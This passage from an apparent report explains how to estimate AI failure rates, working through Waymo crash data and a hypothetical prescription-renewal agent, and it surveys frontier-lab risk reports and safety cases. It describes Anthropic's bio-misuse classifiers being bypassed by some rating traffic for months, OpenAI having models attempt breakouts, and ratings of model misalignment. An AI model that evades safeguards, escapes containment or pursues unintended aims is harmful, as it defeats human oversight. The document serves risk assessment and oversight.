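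Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were empty, and that this accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so its advantage over human drivers can't come mainly from empty seats.

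The reduction varies widely by place and type of crash. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers had in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Waymo's data, there were 96% fewer injuries from crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer from rear-end crashes. An airbag opened in nine head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results don't apply to heavy snow or to freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae's article that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. That is a good reason to publish the breakdown,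 as Waymo does, but it gives little reason to doubt the overall reduction.

### Near misses

When serious failures are too rare to count, the assessor can count the events that come before them. If each serious failure begins with a more common event, called a precursor, then

p(serious) = p(precursor) · P(serious | precursor)

Suppose the prescription agent's checker stops 100 dangerous renewals in a year. The clinics can estimate the rate of such near misses to within about 20%. If they know from targeted tests that the checker fails to catch one in 100 dangerous renewals, they can estimate that about one a year gets through, without waiting years to count the failures.

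The estimate assumes that near misses and serious failures have the same causes. Waymo's record shows how this assumption can fail. Among human drivers in the benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were three. If ten were the right expectation, the chance of three or fewer would be about 1%. Waymo's cars avoid most intersection crashes, and their remaining crashes are mainly rear-end ones, so a typical injury crash involving a Waymo is probably milder than one involving only human drivers. But the events that led to the motorcyclist's death began with a rear-end crash, so the milder types can't be ignored.

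For the prescription agent, the mistake could make the system look safer than it is, because the checker records only the failures it can detect. In the earlier example, where 10% of the agent's failures defeated the checker for a shared reason, the checker stopped 267 dangerous renewals a year and let through 33. If the vendor halved the failures that don't share that cause, the near misses would also fall by half, to about 134, and the clinics would think the agent had become twice as safe. But 31 dangerous renewals a year would still get through, so patients would be hardly any safer.

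Near misses are more reliable as a reason to investigate than as a way to calculate a failure rate. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The Arizona Daily Star found no Phoenix incidents of that kind in the federal data, so at least in Phoenix the company did not wait for a reported crash.

### Looking at the data more than once

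An ordinary 95% upper bound on the probability of failure has a 5% chance of being too low when it is calculated once, at a time chosen in advance. If an assessor recalculates it every day as new data arrive after release, the chance that at least one of the bounds is too low rises above 5%. An assessor who can choose when to stop will also tend to stop when the result looks good.

Checking the bound every day doesn't matter as long as the agent has never failed and the clinics would stop claiming a bound after its first failure. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the bound of 3/n is too low only when n exceeds 3/p, and the agent has a 5% chance of getting that far without failing. An agent with a longer clean record must already have passed that point without failing, so the daily checks add no further chance of error.

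Littlewood's rule of counting only the tests since the last fix doesn't prevent a false claim of reliability if the clinics keep using the agent after a failure. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 10^−3, and after each failure the vendor makes a fix that does nothing and restarts the count. The agent will eventually handle 3,000 requests in a row without failing, by luck. This takes about 19,000 requests on average, or one week, and the vendor could then claim a rate below 10^−3.

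Keeping the whole record is better, but ordinary bounds are still wrong too often. If the clinics recalculate after every request, the chance that at least one of their bounds is too low reaches about 9% by the third failure and 13% by the sixth.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the possible numbers of failures. The bound for no failures gets half of it (2.5%), the bound for one failure gets half of the rest (1.25%), and so on. The total chance of ever publishing a bound that is too low then stays below 5%, however often the clinics check the data.

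| Dangerous renewals so far | Ordinary bound | Bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 6.4/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 9.0/n |

Statisticians call a series of such bounds a confidence sequence, and have more efficient ways to construct one. The vendor's repeated fixes also require dividing the 5% chance of error among versions. If the first version gets half of it, the second a quarter and so on, the fifth needs about 6,500 requests without a failure to support a bound of 10^−3, instead of 3,000.

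A Bayesian assessor with a sound prior can update the estimate every day without correcting for repeated looks, because the number of looks doesn't change the evidence. But a clinic that relies on a vendor's bound may not share the vendor's prior. A bound that is valid at every look protects the clinic even if the vendor chose when to publish.

Waymo updates its figures every quarter and reports ordinary 95% intervals, which don't adjust for repeated checks of the data. The reported reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% in the edition for December 2025, 94% in March and 95% in June. Repeated checks can't explain a result this strong, because the chance of three or fewer crashes when 58 are expected is around 10^−21. Repeated checks matter more for close results, such as a comparison for one city or one type of crash that somebody could pick out from many.

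### Incident databases

An assessor without a fleet may turn to a public database of incidents, but can't calculate a failure rate from it without also knowing how many requests the systems handled and what fraction of failures people reported. Suppose a database lists 12 dangerous renewals by AI agents in a year. If the agents handled ten million requests and people reported every failure, the rate is 1.2 × 10^−6. If they handled two million and people reported one failure in ten, the rate is 6 × 10^−5, or 50 times higher.

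The American database of self-driving crashes is unusually thorough because federal rules require companies to report crashes. But companies don't have to report their mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS therefore couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company.

Comparisons within the crash data can partly make up for missing mileage. A car that is on the road more also gets hit from behind more, so the number of times other drivers run into it can indicate roughly how far it drives. Among human drivers, the ratio of rear-end crashes in which they strike another vehicle to those in which they are struck is one to one. Jang found that in fairly severe rear-end crashes, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23. This ratio would make driverless cars look better than they are if they brake so abruptly that others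 hit them more often, but the mileage-based results for Waymo suggest that this isn't the main explanation. Smart Cities Dive reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of hitting cars from behind was 91% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of being hit was 40% lower. Those reductions imply a ratio of 0.09 to 0.60, or 0.15, which is close to Jang's.

How companies fill in the forms can also distort the results. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the driver, but its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is a poor sign of severity because companies tow cars that can't resume driving on their own, even when the damage is slight. In 791 crashes, only the self-driving car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed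 in 159.

Written descriptions leave out important facts. Jang's language model labelled 18% of the crashes with an open airbag as too minor to report to the police, and in every case the description didn't mention the airbag. The model's output also tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven.

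Unequal reporting makes comparisons even harder. According to IIHS, about half of crashes by human drivers go unreported, while self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile an hour. A simple count would therefore make self-driving cars look worse than they are, and a fall in reports after 2025 could come from the new rules rather than safer driving.

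It can also be unclear whether the AI caused the harm. The motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, but another car then ran over him and drove away. To avoid judging such cases, Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with human crashes counted the same way. This count leaves out crashes that a badly placed Waymo causes between other vehicles without touching them.

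A patient who dies after the prescription agent approves a renewal might have died anyway, and a doctor might have approved the same renewal. The clinics could compare hospital admissions between patients whose renewals the agent handles and similar patients whose renewals doctors handle. But if about 50 admissions a month are normal, chance alone often moves the figure by seven, so one dangerous renewal a month wouldn't show up. To detect failures that rare, someone has to review individual cases, including those nobody has reported as incidents.

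## Deciding when the range of possible risk is wide

The clinics have to decide what the prescription agent may do long before they have reviewed enough cases to know its failure rate. If they have only a range of possible rates, and their limit falls inside it, the decision depends on which part of the range they compare with the limit.

### Mean, upper bound or lower bound

The simulation of people tricking the agent into renewing sedatives gave an average of 2.4 dangerous renewals a year, with 90% of results between 0.11 and 9. The table shows whether the agent would pass at four limits.

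| Limit a year | Lower bound (0.11) | Mean (2.4) | Upper bound (9) | Chance that the true rate is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 4% |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 11% |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 30% |
| 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 96% |

If the limit is 2, the agent fails when judged by its mean estimated rate, even though there is a 70% chance that its true rate is within the limit.

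The mean suits a decision maker who wants the least total harm over many decisions. A regulator that licenses a hundred unrelated systems will overestimate some risks and underestimate others, but if its means are sound, the total harm should be fairly close to the sum of those means. The US rules for commercial space launches use a mean. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast must not exceed 0.0001. However, a mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where there is usually the least evidence. In the sedative simulation, the highest 5% of results account for 38% of the mean.

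The upper bound is the precautionary choice. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the precautionary principle in EU law has justified preventive measures where the science was uncertain. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require upper-bound estimates. An upper bound also gives the vendor a reason to test, since more tests without failures lower it. But precaution can also do harm. If doctors would approve five dangerous sedative renewals a year and the agent's true rate is one, keeping the agent out leads to four more dangerous renewals a year. The choice of confidence level also matters, because the sedative bound is 9 at 95% confidence and 22 at 99%.

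Someone who wants to avoid needless restriction would use the lower bound and intervene only when the evidence shows that the risk is too high. This approach is reasonable for mild harms that the clinics can quickly reverse, such as delays. Jackson's group thinks lower-bound estimates may also be good enough for choosing which safeguards to work on first. The lower bound works badly as a rule for releasing a dangerous system, because a vendor that has never run a test has a lower bound of zero and always passes.

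A lower bound on the failure rate can still settle the decision when failures occur in testing. If the agent approves one dangerous renewal in 10,000 tests, the 95% lower bound on the rate of such approvals is 5 × 10^−6, about 50 times the clinics' target of 10^−7. So 10,000 tests can be enough to rule out that the agent meets the target, although confirming that it does would take far more.

### A score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

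*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts an AI system because its risk score, estimated from testing and field data, is 0.18, below the organisation's limit of 0.25.

The example doesn't include a range for the score. Suppose 0.18 is the share of tests that the system failed. If it failed 9 tests out of 50, the 95% upper bound is 0.29, which is over the limit. If it failed 90 out of 500, the bound is 0.21 and the system passes. The score also has no unit, so a reader can't tell whether it is per request or per year, or how it accounts for severity.

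The example is only a short illustration of statistical reasoning. For decisions based on thresholds, Lee and colleagues recommend carrying the uncertainty through the calculation, checking for correlations and analysing the worst case.

In their case study of a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. Over 200 synthetic cases, the person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. That difference is less than one case in 200, so it is hardly evidence that the AI did better. The limit was 5%, but an observed rate of 2.8% is not enough to show that the true rate is below it. If each case counts only as consistent or inconsistent, five or six inconsistent cases give an upper bound of 5.2% or 5.8%, slightly over the limit. The researchers describe calculating confidence intervals, which could be narrower if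 each case had several scores.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence. For the prescription agent, the main claim might be that the rate of dangerous renewals is at most 10^−7. This could rest on three smaller claims: the test requests resemble real ones, the grader catches dangerous renewals, and the interaction checker runs on every request. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately, and the clinics know which ones to check again after an update. A safety case doesn't produce a probability by itself. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases.

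As in Ord's correction for a flawed analysis, the assessor should state the doubt about each claim and the failure rate if it were false. Suppose the doubts about the three claims are 5%, 2% and 1%, and that separate evidence from staged release shows that the rate would be no worse than 10^−5 if any of them were false. The total doubt is at most 8%, so the average rate is at most

0.92 × 10^−7 + 0.08 × 10^−5 ≈ 9 × 10^−7

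This is nine times the rate in the main claim. More than half of it comes from doubt about whether the tests resemble real requests, so more work on that question would help most.

Claims that seem too obvious to check can also be false. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* describes such a case at Anthropic. Between May 2025 and April 2026, some of the traffic from outside firms that collect human ratings of Anthropic's models bypassed the classifiers meant to detect dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges were involved. Anthropic re-examined the exchanges and found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations. After manually reviewing the relevant outside cases, it concluded that none had clearly given anyone significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its risk rating because a safeguard it had thought was active had been off for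 months. A safety case should therefore record when someone last checked that each safeguard was working.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that making these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

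### When no affordable test can show the target

If the clinics can't run the 30 million tests the target requires, they can collect other evidence, such as tests of the checker. They can also reduce the risk without a better estimate of the failure rate.

One way is to reduce exposure by having the agent handle fewer requests. The target allows an average of 0.1 dangerous renewals a year. If staged release has established a bound of 10^−5 per request, the agent can handle 10,000 requests a year, 1% of the total, and stay within that limit. With a checker that lets through 2% of the agent's dangerous renewals, the bound falls to 2 × 10^−7 and the agent can handle half of all requests. Handling fewer requests limits the total harm but doesn't reduce the risk to patients whose requests the agent does handle.

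The clinics can also limit the harm a single action can do. Renewing a medicine for a week instead of 90 days would give staff a chance to correct a mistake before the patient had taken much of it. But doing this for everyone would bring about 13 times as many requests, each with its own chance of failure, so it makes more sense to do it only for patients who have recently left hospital. The clinics could also install each drug-database update at one clinic in ten before the rest. A faulty update that would have caused 1,000 dangerous renewals would then cause about 100, if staff noticed it equally quickly.

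AI developers use similar measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting off internet access for the systems that train its frontier models, and regularly having its strongest models try to break out. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

Another option is to send every request for a high-risk drug to a pharmacist. If 5% of requests involve such drugs and each takes two minutes to review, this would take about 1,700 hours a year, compared with 33,000 hours for reviewing everything. But the rule works only if the list of high-risk drugs is almost complete. Suppose the agent has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, which still leaves open the possibility of as many as 300 dangerous renewals a year. If the list covers 99% of these and the pharmacists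 make no mistakes, three a year could still get through. To meet the target, the list could miss no more than one in 3,000 dangerous renewals. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 9,000 known dangerous renewals, all involving drugs on the list.

A list of drug names can also miss dangerous combinations. Ibuprofen might not be on it, but renewing ibuprofen can be dangerous if a hospital has just started the patient on a blood thinner. It would be safer to list the drugs the agent may renew and send all other renewals to a pharmacist, so that a drug nobody thought about gets a human review. Ordinary software should apply the list, because the agent might misread a drug's name. Neither measure helps if the patient's record omits the blood thinner, so renewals for patients who have recently left hospital should go to the pharmacist too.

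The last option is not to deploy the agent. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Whether this is the safest choice for the clinics depends on who would handle the requests instead. If doctors approve one dangerous renewal in 100,000 requests, they approve ten a year and don't meet the target either. The clinics should not deploy the agent if doctors do better and the upper bound on its risk is still over the limit after the other measures.

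A system's marginal risk is its risk compared with that of what it replaces. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many organisations now rely on marginal risk, but that AI developers use different baselines, including human performance. The baseline can also drift. If a company compares each new model with the previous one and accepts a 10% increase in risk every time, the risk will be 2.6 times as high after ten models.

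### Is more evidence worth its cost?

Evidence helps a decision only if some possible result would change the decision. The value of the evidence is the expected loss from the best choice now minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing the result.

Suppose the clinics would pay $500,000 to prevent a dangerous renewal. The pharmacist rule costs $100,000 a year, at $60 an hour, and we assume for simplicity that it prevents all dangerous renewals. The assessor gives the agent's failure rate the same probabilities as in the earlier risk curve example.

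| Failure rate | Probability | Yearly cost without the pharmacist rule | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 50% | $5,000 | No pharmacist |
| 10^−7 | 30% | $50,000 | No pharmacist |
| 10^−6 | 20% | $500,000 | Pharmacist |

Without the rule, the average cost is $117,500 a year, so the clinics should use the pharmacist. If they could learn the true rate, they would pay for the pharmacist only when it was 10^−6, and their average cost would be

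0.5 × $5,000 + 0.3 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $37,500

Knowing the rate is therefore worth $62,500 a year, and no test can be worth more than that for this decision.

Testing 10,000 requests would not change the clinics' decision. Even if the test found no failures, the average cost without the pharmacist would still be about $117,000, so the clinics would keep the rule. They would need to test about 255,000 requests without a failure before dropping it.

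Three million tests would be worth about $53,000 a year. There is a 72% chance that all of them would be clean, in which case the clinics could drop the pharmacist rule at an average cost of about $26,000 a year. If pharmacists checked every result, the tests would cost $6 million. If an automatic grader checked them instead and flagged one safe result in 1,000, pharmacists would need only about 100 hours, or $6,000, to check the false alarms. The tests would then be a good investment if the grader is reliable, the agent is cheap to run and the version stays in use for a year. If the vendor replaced the agent every month and the old tests no longer counted, the evidence would be worth about $4,400 per version, less than the $6,000 spent checking false alarms.

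These values depend on the assessor's probabilities, so it is worth repeating the calculation with different ones. The calculation leaves out the chance that testing reveals a failure mode nobody had listed, which could make a test worth more than its calculated value.

### What current rules and reports ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. It doesn't apply to the clinics, but it could apply to the company that provides the model inside their agent. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the code to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give a number, a range or an adjective. The code's examples include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, and "unlikely" paired with "high" impact.

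Companies then compare the risk with tiers, which they must define at least partly by what a model can do. They must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that tests don't bring out a model's full abilities or that people get around its safeguards. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release.

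As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish assessments of risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures set a threshold for severity but no limit on probability, so two companies could report the same catastrophic risk with probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

Anthropic mostly describes risk in words rather than numbers. One main claim in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In four supporting claims, the report rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together these claims could justify the stronger rating, but only if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose the first leaves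 a 20% chance of such misalignment, and each of the others cuts the odds by two-thirds. If all four are independent, the chance falls to 0.9%. If the last three share an assumption and so count as one line of evidence, it falls only to 8%. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the claims are independent enough to justify "very unlikely".

A news report on Webull describes two further ratings from August. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research and development as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models.

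Outside reviewers can test such ratings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Reviewers who have only a report can judge its reasoning, but they can't easily find out whether a safeguard was switched on.

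OpenAI classifies its models by capability. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The category describes what the model can do and gives no probability that anyone will be harmed. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

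In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide capability limits, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model passes each one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures capability rather than harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

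### Numerical limits and false precision

The main argument for numerical limits is that other people can check them. A change in rating from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. Numbers also let people compare systems, add up their risks and set a safety margin of a known size.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists the arguments against setting a numerical limit on risk. The most important is that nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks of frontier AI, especially those of rare catastrophes and unforeseen failures. It can also be very difficult to agree on an acceptable level, and a limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. *Certified Safe* calls it unreasonable to expect frontier AI to match the precision of the space-launch limit, though it acknowledges that better methods may be developed.

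These arguments are strong against relying on a single figure but weaker against a range, because an adjective such as "low" rests on the same poor evidence and usually reveals less about how poor it is. Readers may still remember the number and forget the range, so the limit should specify the unit of use, the confidence level and whether it applies to the mean of the risk estimate or to a bound. For the prescription agent, the rule could be that the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals must be below 10^−7 per request. The clinics could apply that rule even if the agent did not yet meet it.

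For an AI catastrophe, the range of possible risk may be so wide that almost any sensible limit falls inside it, so a numerical limit alone can't settle the decision. Capability thresholds are easier to apply because developers can test what a model can do. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that these thresholds often neglect outside factors that affect the risk, such as who might attack. It points to recent work that uses risk models to set the thresholds. A developer could estimate the capability level at which the upper bound on harm would exceed the limit, set the threshold below that level, and test whether the model reaches it. The estimate would still be uncertain, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to set the threshold too high, so someone independent should check both the estimate and the margin between it and the threshold.
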